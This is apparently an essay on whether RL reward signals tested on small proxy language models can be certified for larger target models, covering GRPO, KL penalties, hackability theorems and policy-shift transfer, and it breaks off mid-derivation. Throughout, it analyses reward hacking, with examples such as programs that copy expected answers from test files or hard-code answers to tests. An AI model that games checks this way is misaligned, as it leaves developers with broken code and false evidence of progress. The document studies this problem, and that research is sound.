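# Certifying reward signals for larger reinforcement-learning systems with small proxy models

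## Rewards, proxy models and what certification would mean

In reinforcement learning (RL) for language models, the model writes responses to a prompt, a procedure gives each response a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to improve its reasoning, its code or its manner with users. They rarely know in advance whether a given reward will teach what they hope, and a full run on a large model is expensive, so they often try the reward on a small model first. The difficulty is deciding which conclusions about the large model such a trial justifies.

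### From a policy to a training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. This makes it a policy, the RL term for a rule that turns a situation into a probability distribution over actions. Sampling one token after another produces a complete response. A rollout is one such response, or one whole episode in which the model acts over many turns. In classical RL, an agent acts many times in an environment that changes in response to its actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the setup for language models is usually simpler, with one prompt and one response making up the episode and a single reward covering the whole response.

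Take a reward for writing code. The prompt $x$ describes a programming problem, the response $y$ is a program, and the developers hold $K$ unit tests, small automatic checks that each run the program on one input and compare the output with the right answer. The reward is the share of tests passed:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

where $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare this pass-rate reward with a stricter binary one, which pays 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for anything else.

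Training aims to raise the average reward over prompts and rollouts. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the algorithm estimates from a batch of rollouts which change to the model's parameters $\theta$ would raise it, and takes a small step that way. For one rollout the policy-gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the response, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than some baseline. The tokens of the response become more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The baseline reduces noise. Without it, a mediocre program with a reward of 0.4 would be made more probable just because its reward is above zero.

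Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes its baseline from the responses themselves. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Li and colleagues), and GRPO scores them against each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a group of four programs passes 84, 40, 20 and 0 per cent of the tests. The mean is 0.36, the standard deviation about 0.31, and the advantages come to roughly +1.54, +0.13, −0.51 and −1.16. Under the binary reward all four programs score 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The arithmetic matters for trials on small models, because the training signal depends on the spread of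 scores within a group as well as on the reward function. A weak model that never solves a problem gets no signal from the binary reward, while a stronger one that solves it one time in four gets plenty from the same reward on the same prompt.

Many set-ups add a brake. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\big]$$

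where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy (usually the model as it stood before RL), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises a learned reward and nothing else may exploit the errors in it. In practice the training code estimates the penalty token by token, from the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. The brake has gone out of fashion where automatic checkers supply the reward. Lambert notes that many such set-ups switch it off entirely, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a GRPO-like algorithm with no KL term at all, in line with large-scale training reports. GRPO still clips the size of individual updates,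 but in these runs no term in the objective ties the final model to the original.

### Checkers and learned rewards

Unit tests are a kind of checker, a program that compares a response with fixed rules or a known answer. Checkers suit mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers train a reward model instead. People, or another model, compare pairs of responses, and a language model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response $a_1$ beats $a_0$ is $\sigma(R(a_1) - R(a_0))$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A third option is to ask a general-purpose language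 model to judge the responses and use its verdict directly.

Checker rewards and learned rewards can both be wrong, though learned rewards are wrong in more places and less predictably. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes checker rewards as reliable and beyond the policy's direct manipulation. That is true of the arithmetic in a test harness but much less true of the tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that flaws, including loopholes in the programs that validate answers, can survive two rounds of pruning a synthetic test suite. Its reward formula allows for these flaws by capping partial credit at a tenth of a point.

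### The training reward and the intended objective

The training reward is the score that training optimises. It stands in for the intended objective, which is what the developers want. In the coding case, they want a program that is correct and fast enough on every valid input, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Li and colleagues give an example in which the reward and the objective conflict. The task was to replace each cell of a grid of integers with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells into a single enormous integer, then divided it by each cell in turn. It passed 84 per cent of the tests before running out of time, and no small change would fix it. Another program took a sound approach but contained a logical error, and it passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward made the first approach more likely and the second, more promising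 one less likely.

The same researchers also took 392 problems on which none of a model's sampled programs passed every test, and had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, label each failed program as either a near miss, meaning close to a correct solution, or on the wrong track. Both kinds appeared in 318 problems, and in 116 of those the best wrong-track program scored higher than the best near miss. In 225 of the 392 problems, GRPO would have made at least one wrong-track program more likely and at least one near miss less likely. One language model supplied all the labels, so the exact fractions are uncertain, but this misranking is clearly common.

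Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the training reward but fails the intended objective. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the training reward is still rising but performance on the intended objective is falling.

The literature uses "proxy" in two unrelated senses. Some papers use it for a reward or reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls the reward that training optimises the "proxy reward" and contrasts it with a "ground truth" reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a "proxy" reward model of between 1 and 3 billion parameters with a "gold" one, which is an 8-billion-parameter model in some experiments and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano in others. The gold model is itself only a better stand-in for what people want. Elsewhere, a proxy is a small model that replaces a larger one in an experiment.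 A sentence such as "the proxy was exploited" is therefore ambiguous. It is clearer to use "proxy model" only for the small model on which developers try out a reward, and "target model" for the larger one they intend it for.

### Why the trials run on small models

The policy being trained must generate its own rollouts at every step, and a larger policy generates them more slowly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 RL steps took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 32 A100 GPUs, and about 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper does not restate the number of GPUs for the larger run, but if it was the same, the smaller run used about half as many GPU-hours.

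Saving half is modest for one run, but the total saving grows with the number of candidate rewards, since each needs its own run, and with the size of the target model. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours on a single RL run with a model of only 8 billion parameters. A team cannot compare the pass-rate reward, the binary reward and a few weighted versions if each run takes that many GPU-hours.

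### Three claims a small trial might support

If training a 1.5B proxy model on the pass-rate reward goes well, someone could take the result as evidence that the reward is learnable, that the update it causes would help the target model, or that the target model will not hack the reward. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Learnability is a modest claim. It holds if training on the reward produces lasting improvement rather than noise or collapse, and the trial tests this directly, at least for the proxy model. A rising training reward is not enough to establish it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards that need no answer key, including one that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the training reward rose while accuracy in mathematics fell. Results also differed between models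 of the same size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, largely held up, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science questions. The length of the trial matters too, because stopping early can favour the wrong reward. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, on a 7B model, the pass-rate reward was ahead of the binary one early on. After 768 steps the two were level on first attempts (40.9 against 40.6 per cent of test problems solved), and the pass-rate reward was behind with 16 attempts per problem (55.6 against 57.6 per cent).

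The transfer claim is that changing the target model's behaviour in the same direction that RL changed the proxy model's would make the target better at the intended task. This can fail if, for example, the proxy gained mainly by learning to handle empty inputs and the target is a 7B model that already handles them. Transfer can also help models that start out stronger than the proxy. Feng and colleagues apply the change that RL made in a 1.5B model to larger models, and report gains even for those that were already better than the small one. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics, so their result is evidence about transfer but not about reward hacking.

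The claim that the target model will not hack the reward is by far the hardest to establish, because it rules out a behaviour in a model that nobody has trained yet. A larger model can write programs that the small one could not, including ones that recognise the tests and return canned answers. In one environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a hack rate of 0.08 for a 1.5B model, 0.48 at 7B and 0.65 at 14B, so a trial on the smallest model alone would have found little hacking. However, for models that take both images and text, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking declined with size, though at 32B it persisted even under the better of two reward designs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models, because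 training, prompting and tasks vary along with size. That seems right, and it means a developer cannot assume even whether a small model will underestimate or overestimate hacking in the target.

Showing that a policy can learn from a reward doesn't show that the reward resists hacking, because policies learn hacks too. A model that learns to special-case the unit tests will also produce a good learning curve.

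### The missing certificate

Certifying a reward signal means giving enough evidence from the proxy model to rely on a stated claim about the target model. A useful certificate would have to make a specific prediction, for example that after 1,500 training steps with the pass-rate reward, a particular 7B model will special-case the tests in fewer than 1% of its programs. It would also need a record of how often past predictions of that kind came true.

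No such procedure seems to have been published. Two searches of arXiv found none, though they would have missed unpublished practice inside companies and anything that appeared only elsewhere. The related work they did return falls short. Khatri and colleagues fit curves that predict the later part of an RL run from its beginning, but each curve holds the model and training data fixed, so it extrapolates over compute and not from one model to another. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes learning a reward model that stays robust against the best policy trained on it. This bears directly on reward hacking, but it addresses the gap between a learned reward and human intent, not the gap between a small model and a large one.

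The closest match is *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It studies mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") of which only a few run for any token. Wang and colleagues build a proxy by grouping similar experts and keeping only the most heavily used one from each group, without retraining. The proxy shares its backbone with the target, so the two are far more closely related than separately trained models are, and a training step needs up to 33 times fewer resources. In ordinary RL runs, the proxy reproduced the main trends of the original's reward and KL curves. Under deliberate faults, it went wrong in the same direction and with similar timing, but these were engineering faults, such as numerical errors and unstable optimisation. Wang and colleagues warn that shrinking a model's components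 in proportion does not preserve the conditions under which reward hacking and overoptimisation emerge, because these depend on the balance between capacity and regularisation. They base this warning on earlier literature and did not test it.

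## What a pass on a small model can and cannot prove

Suppose a 1.5B proxy model trains on the pass-rate reward for 1,500 steps. Its programs get better on hidden tests, and reviewers who read thousands of them find no hacks. The reward has passed, but the result describes only the policies the proxy model went through during that run, and a 7B target model will go through different ones. Some limits on what we can learn about the target's policies from the proxy's are logical, so careful measurement on the proxy cannot remove them.

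### Hackability belongs to a set of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when hacking is possible. Write $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ for the average training reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $J_{\text{int}}(\pi)$ for its average value under the intended objective. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

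$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi') > J_{\text{train}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{int}}(\pi') < J_{\text{int}}(\pi)$$

A move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes things worse. If $\Pi$ contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on $\Pi$. Skalse and colleagues deliberately made the definition free of assumptions about how training might get from one policy to the other, because RL often stops short of the best policy and sometimes jumps to a new behaviour without warning.

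One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the training reward counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1, so the reward is hackable. If a smaller battery limits the robot to one room, the same reward is unhackable, because no switch that raises it lowers the value to the owner.

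If two rewards are hackable on a set of policies, they are hackable on every larger set that contains it, since the larger set still includes the two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Unhackability carries over only to subsets.

Skalse and colleagues show that hacking is possible on the set of all stochastic policies, meaning all rules that may choose at random among actions, except in two trivial cases. In the first, one reward is constant across the set. In the second, both rewards rank every policy in the same order, and the paper calls such rewards equivalent.

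The reason is easiest to see if a policy can start by choosing at random which of two other policies to follow. If two rewards were unhackable, some policy would be best under both and another would be worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives a range of policies that both rewards rank in the same order. Suppose another policy matches the mixture with 70 per cent of the best policy on training reward, but only the 50 per cent mixture on the intended objective. It then has a higher training reward and a lower intended value than the 60 per cent mixture, so the rewards are hackable. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture under both, which makes the rewards equivalent.

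Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to extend the result to policies without the initial coin toss. The extended result covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, roughly a region with some volume. Policies within a small margin of the best form such a region, as do nearly deterministic policies, so the result still applies when only well-trained models are considered.

For any finite set of policies and any intended objective, however, some non-constant training reward is unhackable without being equivalent to the objective. It may tie two policies that the objective ranks differently, or rank two that the objective ties, but it never puts two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that was implicit in the original proof: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each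 state, must not all lie on one line.

This matters because a trial examines only a finite set of policies, the checkpoints that the developers saved and tested. If those checkpoints meet the condition, there is a reward that passes on all of them but is not equivalent to the intended objective. By the result for all stochastic policies, that reward is hackable on the set of all stochastic policies, even though it passed the trial.

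Some published guarantees cover even smaller sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is not hackable on a set containing only the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy.

The theorems concern whether hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to it. They call their definition arguably too strict because it counts policies that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so, with low training reward and high intended value, would be enough to make the rewards hackable. The result for all stochastic policies also doesn't apply directly to a neural network. A model with a few billion parameters can represent only a small part of the possible distributions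 over long responses, and that part may not contain an open subset. For infinite policy sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a simplified reward is safe and another where it is not. Whether a simplified reward is safe for a real model therefore depends on which policies the model can reach.

### Three behaviours, two models

Take three things a model might do when asked for a program.

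| Behaviour | Training reward | Intended value | Can the proxy model produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a program that handles only simple inputs | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| B: a sound program that misses some edge cases | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| C: a program that copies the expected answers from the test files | 1.0 | 0.1 | No |

The proxy model starts by producing mostly A, and as RL moves it towards B, its training reward and intended value rise together. The two are equal for every mixture of A and B, so the rewards are unhackable on everything the proxy model can do. The target model can also produce C, and replacing B with C raises the training reward by 0.1 but lowers the intended value by 0.8. Repeating the proxy trial with a hundred random seeds would not reveal this, because the proxy model never produces C.

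A failed trial would have been more useful. If the proxy model had produced C, the developers would have a program that their tests score at 1.0, and it would get the same score if a larger model wrote it. The trial would not show whether a larger model would write that program, but it would reveal a flaw in the reward that the developers could fix.

### What each model can reach

In this example, the proxy can do a subset of what the target can do, but this may not hold for real models. RL can reinforce only the responses a model samples, so a response with a probability of one in a trillion is very unlikely ever to be reinforced, even though softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. The responses a model can reach in practice depend on its training data and earlier fine-tuning as well as its size, so a real proxy and target may each reach behaviours that the other does not.

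*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. The proof uses two good outputs and two families of starting policies, where each family can find one output but almost never produces the other. A reward model that singled out the first output taught the first family quickly but could be arbitrarily slow to teach the second, and a reward model for the second output did the reverse. All the starting policies had the same average quality, so ability does not explain the difference. In experiments with models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families and four public reward models, the best reward model also changed from one language model to another. Even learnability, the most modest of the three claims, therefore depends on both the reward and the starting policy.

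A result on one model may not carry over even to another of similar size. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. About 13 per cent of the trained model's responses followed a strategy absent from the 16 responses sampled before training, though 16 samples would easily miss a rare strategy.

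If RL mostly reweights what a model can already do, the target model's hacks will mostly be things it could do before RL. The proxy model can miss some of these hacks and produce others that the target never would. For example, a small model that cannot solve the problems might learn to hard-code answers to the easiest tests, while a larger model would solve the problems.

### No hacks in N rollouts

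Even for the proxy model, a clean record leaves some room for hacking. Suppose each rollout is a hack with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in $N$ rollouts is $(1-p)^N$, and the 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular adverse event. The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

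With $N$ = 100,000 the limit is 0.00003. That is a strong result about the proxy model, but it places no limit on the target's hack rate. If the target hacks at a rate of 0.001, a million training rollouts contain about 1,000 hacks, all of them rewarded. A sample of only 3,000 rollouts from the target itself would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one hack.

GRPO can amplify a hack that appears in only one program in a thousand. With groups of 16, almost every hack is grouped with 15 honest programs. If those all score 0.9 and the hack scores 1.0, the hack's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. A score of 0.91 would give the hack practically the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Each such update tends to make the hack more likely, so its rate can rise above 0.001.

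The limit of $3/N$ also depends on conditions that trials can easily fail to meet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a detector catches only half of all hacks, the limit doubles to 0.00006. The rollouts must also be independent, which is harder to ensure. Suppose the 100,000 rollouts are 100 programs for each of 1,000 problems, and whether the model hacks depends almost entirely on the problem. The trial then has closer to 1,000 independent observations, and the limit is nearer 0.003. If the rollouts are collected during training, the policy changes at every step, so the limit applies only to the average hack rate over the run, and the rate at the end may be higher.

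### Low error on one distribution

Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on a sample of responses. The sample often comes from the model before RL, and training moves the policy away from that distribution, so a small error on the sample does not guarantee that the reward is safe to train on.

Suppose the target model starts by producing the three behaviours with probabilities of 0.599 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.001 for C. The training reward is exact for A and B and wrong by 0.9 for C, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.00081. The correlation between training reward and intended value is 0.993. The reward looks excellent by either measure, but it is wrong by 0.9 every time for a policy that always produces C.

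Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the two errors through the distance that the policy has moved. Up to a constant factor, their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\big|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \kappa(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\hat r$ is the training reward, $r^*$ the intended value and $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error under the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 for a policy that has not moved, and it grows as the policy favours responses that were rare at the start. For a policy that always produces C it is 1/0.001, or 1,000, and $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.00081}$ is 0.9, exactly the error above. If the developers had measured the error on the proxy model's responses, they would have found zero. But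 $\kappa$ would then be infinite for any policy that produces C, and the inequality would give no limit.

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the average intended value is 0.60 for a single response and 0.89 for the best of 10. It then drops to 0.39 for the best of 1,000 and 0.14 for the best of 3,000, because that many samples almost always include a C. Using a public reward model, Huang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also prove that the shortfall can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small, whichever algorithm selects the response.

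*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) disputes the choice of squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the selected response. According to the paper, best-of-N is optimal under a measure based on pairwise win rates, but hacking can still occur when $N$ is large.

Fluri and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of the dangers of optimising learned rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the theory measures performance by normalised regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible value divided by the gap between best and worst. A policy that always produces A has a normalised regret of 0.625 here, and one that always produces C has 1. Marklund and colleagues object that distance from the best outcome does not separate a disappointing policy from a harmful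 one. A target model that produces A both before and after training has not improved, but it has done no new damage. A certificate therefore needs to state its threshold, and the model's performance before RL is a natural choice.

### Assumptions that would make a pass informative

A pass on the proxy model can still count as evidence if something links the two models. One possible link is that the proxy model also sampled every behaviour the target model samples during training, and did so often enough for the developers to notice and score it. In that case, behaviour C could not surprise them. This assumption is most plausible for models from the same family, trained on the same data, and for tasks that leave little room for inventive solutions. It is hard to defend in general, because developers build larger models to do things that smaller ones cannot.

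Another link is bounded movement, meaning that training keeps the target model close to its starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They start from the correlation $r$ between the training reward and the intended objective on the behaviour of a base policy, and they speak of hacking when optimisation leaves the policy worse than that base on the intended objective. Their theorem sets a minimum for the change in intended value:

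$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{int}}}{\sigma_{\text{int}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change from the base policy, each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which equals $\kappa - 1$ in the example above. The theorem covers only policies whose behaviours all have nonzero probability under the base policy.

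A KL penalty is one way to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. The best policy under that penalty gives each response its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the target model with three behaviours, C makes up 0.7 per cent of responses when $\beta$ = 0.1. The average intended value rises from 0.60 to 0.89, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.86. When $\beta$ = 0.01, C makes up 98 per cent of responses, the training reward reaches 0.998 and the intended value falls to 0.11. Without the KL term, which many set-ups with automatic checkers omit, the highest-scoring policy produces C every time.

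Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, although the intended objective was short journeys. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps, and the score on the intended objective fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. With a chi-squared penalty on the situations and actions the policy visits, the score instead rose to about −1,150. In a language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the intended objective. Training without a penalty lowered the score from 16.4 to 9.2, while KL and chi-squared penalties raised it to 16.8 and 16.9 respectively.

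Certification is difficult because $r$ must come from the target model's responses. Its value of 0.993 depends on the one response in a thousand that is C. On the proxy model's responses, $r$ is exactly 1, and with that value the formula would make any amount of movement look safe.

A third link would be a hack rate that changes gradually with model size, so that a limit at one size constrains the rate at the next. Suppose the rate at most triples each time the number of parameters doubles. A limit of 0.00003 at 1.5B then becomes about 0.0008 at 12B, which still allows up to about 800 hacks in a million rollouts. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* measured a sixfold rise between 1.5B and 7B in one environment, or slightly more than a doubling of the rate for each doubling of parameters.

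Developers cannot estimate the growth rate from a single proxy model, so they would need trials at several sizes. Even then, the projection fails if a new behaviour appears between the largest model tested and the target. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimisation at first raised both rewards, but then the intended reward suddenly collapsed. A curve fitted to the results before the collapse would not have predicted it.

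## Extracting the update direction from a small training run

The difference between a proxy model's checkpoints before and after a small RL run shows what RL changed. Developers can train a larger model to change in the same way without running the reward on it. The method uses an identity that links the change in a policy to the reward that produced it.

### From a reward to a policy shift

Write $p_0$ for the proxy model before RL and $p_1$ for the proxy model after it. For a single prompt $x$, RL with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximises

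$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, solve the one-token version of this problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint, and the algebra for whole responses is identical. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

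$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \eta = 0$$

Only the reward and the log-ratio vary from one response to another, so the log-ratio must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating and rescaling gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. If training reached it, then $p_1 = \pi^*$, and taking logarithms gives the identity:

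$$\Delta(x,y) = \log p_1(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The left-hand side is the policy shift. $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the difference between two responses' shifts is the difference between their rewards divided by $\beta$, and the response with the larger shift had the larger reward. Feng and colleagues therefore call the shift an implicit reward.

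For example, suppose each response is one of three tokens, and RL moves the proxy model's probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The log-probabilities change by −0.69, +0.69 and −0.29. With $\beta = 1$, rewards of 0, 1.39 and 0.41 would produce this change. Their exponentials are 1, 4 and 1.5. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and dividing by the total of 2 gives the new distribution. Rewards of 10, 11.39 and 10.41 would do the same, as would rewards of 0, 0.139 and 0.041 with $\beta = 0.1$, so these cases can't be distinguished from the checkpoints alone.

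### What a token's shift measures

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the policy shift is a sum too:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \sum_t \delta_t(y_t), \qquad \delta_t(a) = \log p_1(a \mid s_t) - \log p_0(a \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The two checkpoints give a number for every token in a program, while a unit-test harness gives only one score for the whole program.

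It is tempting to read $\delta_t(a)$ as the reward for writing token $a$, but a checker pays nothing until the response is complete. Applying the identity to partial responses gives a more exact reading:

$$\delta_t(a) = \log Z(s_t, a) - \log Z(s_t)$$

where $Z(s)$ is now the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the untrained proxy model might finish from $s$. The shift measures how much the token improves the proxy model's prospects. Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with $\beta = 1$. A token that raises the proxy's chance of finishing correctly from 10 to 60 per cent has a shift of 0.55. If the same token opens a line of reasoning that the proxy cannot complete, its chance stays at 10 per cent and the shift is 0, even if a larger model would have finished the argument easily. So the subtraction doesn't remove every trace of the small model's limits.

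### What the identity assumes

The derivation needs a KL penalty and a run that reached the optimum. In the main experiments, however, Feng and colleagues, in their own RL runs, and Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, trained their proxy models using GRPO with the KL coefficient $\beta$ set to zero. The formula then no longer holds, because the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. At the optimum of KL-regularised training, the policy shift is mathematically equivalent to the reward that trained the small model, as Feng and colleagues describe it, but this equivalence does not hold for these runs.

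A run that stops early can still come close to the formula. If each training step multiplied the probability of every response by $e^{cr}$, for some small constant $c$, and then rescaled, the policy after $n$ steps would be proportional to $p_0 e^{ncr}$. This is the KL-regularised optimum for $\beta = 1/(nc)$. GRPO only approximates this process because it learns from sampled responses, clips its updates, and divides by each group's standard deviation, which makes the effective scale differ from prompt to prompt.

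Wu and colleagues say that the implicit-reward interpretation holds approximately when training had no explicit KL term. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) applies the same idea to image and video generators. Some of its small models stayed near the original only because training stopped early, and for those the paper treats the difference between checkpoints as a direction, not as a calibrated value of $r/\beta$. The same interpretation seems right for the language-model experiments.

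Developers also cannot use the identity to confirm its premise. For any $\beta$ and any two checkpoints that give nonzero probability to the same responses, the second checkpoint is exactly optimal for the reward $\beta\Delta$. An implicit reward therefore always exists, whether or not it resembles the score that the developers used. If the run also made answers longer, or weakened a skill that the reward didn't measure, the shift includes those changes too.

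Even when the premise holds, $\beta$ is unknown. Feng and colleagues point out that the size of the shift depends on the reward's scale and the penalty's strength, and that neither can be worked out from the checkpoints. A transfer strength that works for one proxy model may be far too high for another.

The ratio is also meaningless where neither checkpoint's probabilities are reliable. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, its shift is 2.3, more than three times the largest shift in the three-token example. Training may never have sampled that token, in which case the change is a side effect of updates made for other reasons. Feng and colleagues warn that such ratios can be large without indicating any improvement. They suspect that the problem gets worse late in long responses, where the larger model's text no longer resembles anything the small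 model would generate.

*Waypoint-OPD* (2026) offers a possible filter. It splits the RL run at an intermediate checkpoint and compares the shift before that point with the shift after it. The method passes the signal where the two shifts point the same way and blocks it where they are unrelated or opposed. Agreement suggests steady pressure from the reward, though a steady side effect would also pass the filter.

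### Applying the shift to a larger model

Write $q_0$ for the target model's starting policy and $q_\theta$ for the target as it trains. The transfer objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim q_\theta}\left[\sum_a q_\theta(a \mid s_t)\left(\delta_t(a) - \lambda \log\frac{q_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{q_0(a \mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

The target generates its own rollouts. At each position, both proxy checkpoints assign probabilities to the next token given the same text, and the target receives a reward of $\delta_t(a)$ for choosing token $a$. The logarithm on the right, averaged over the target's choices, is the KL divergence from its starting policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Training updates only the target's parameters and does not run the original checker on its responses.

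For a fixed position the problem has the same form as the one above, with $\delta_t$ in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

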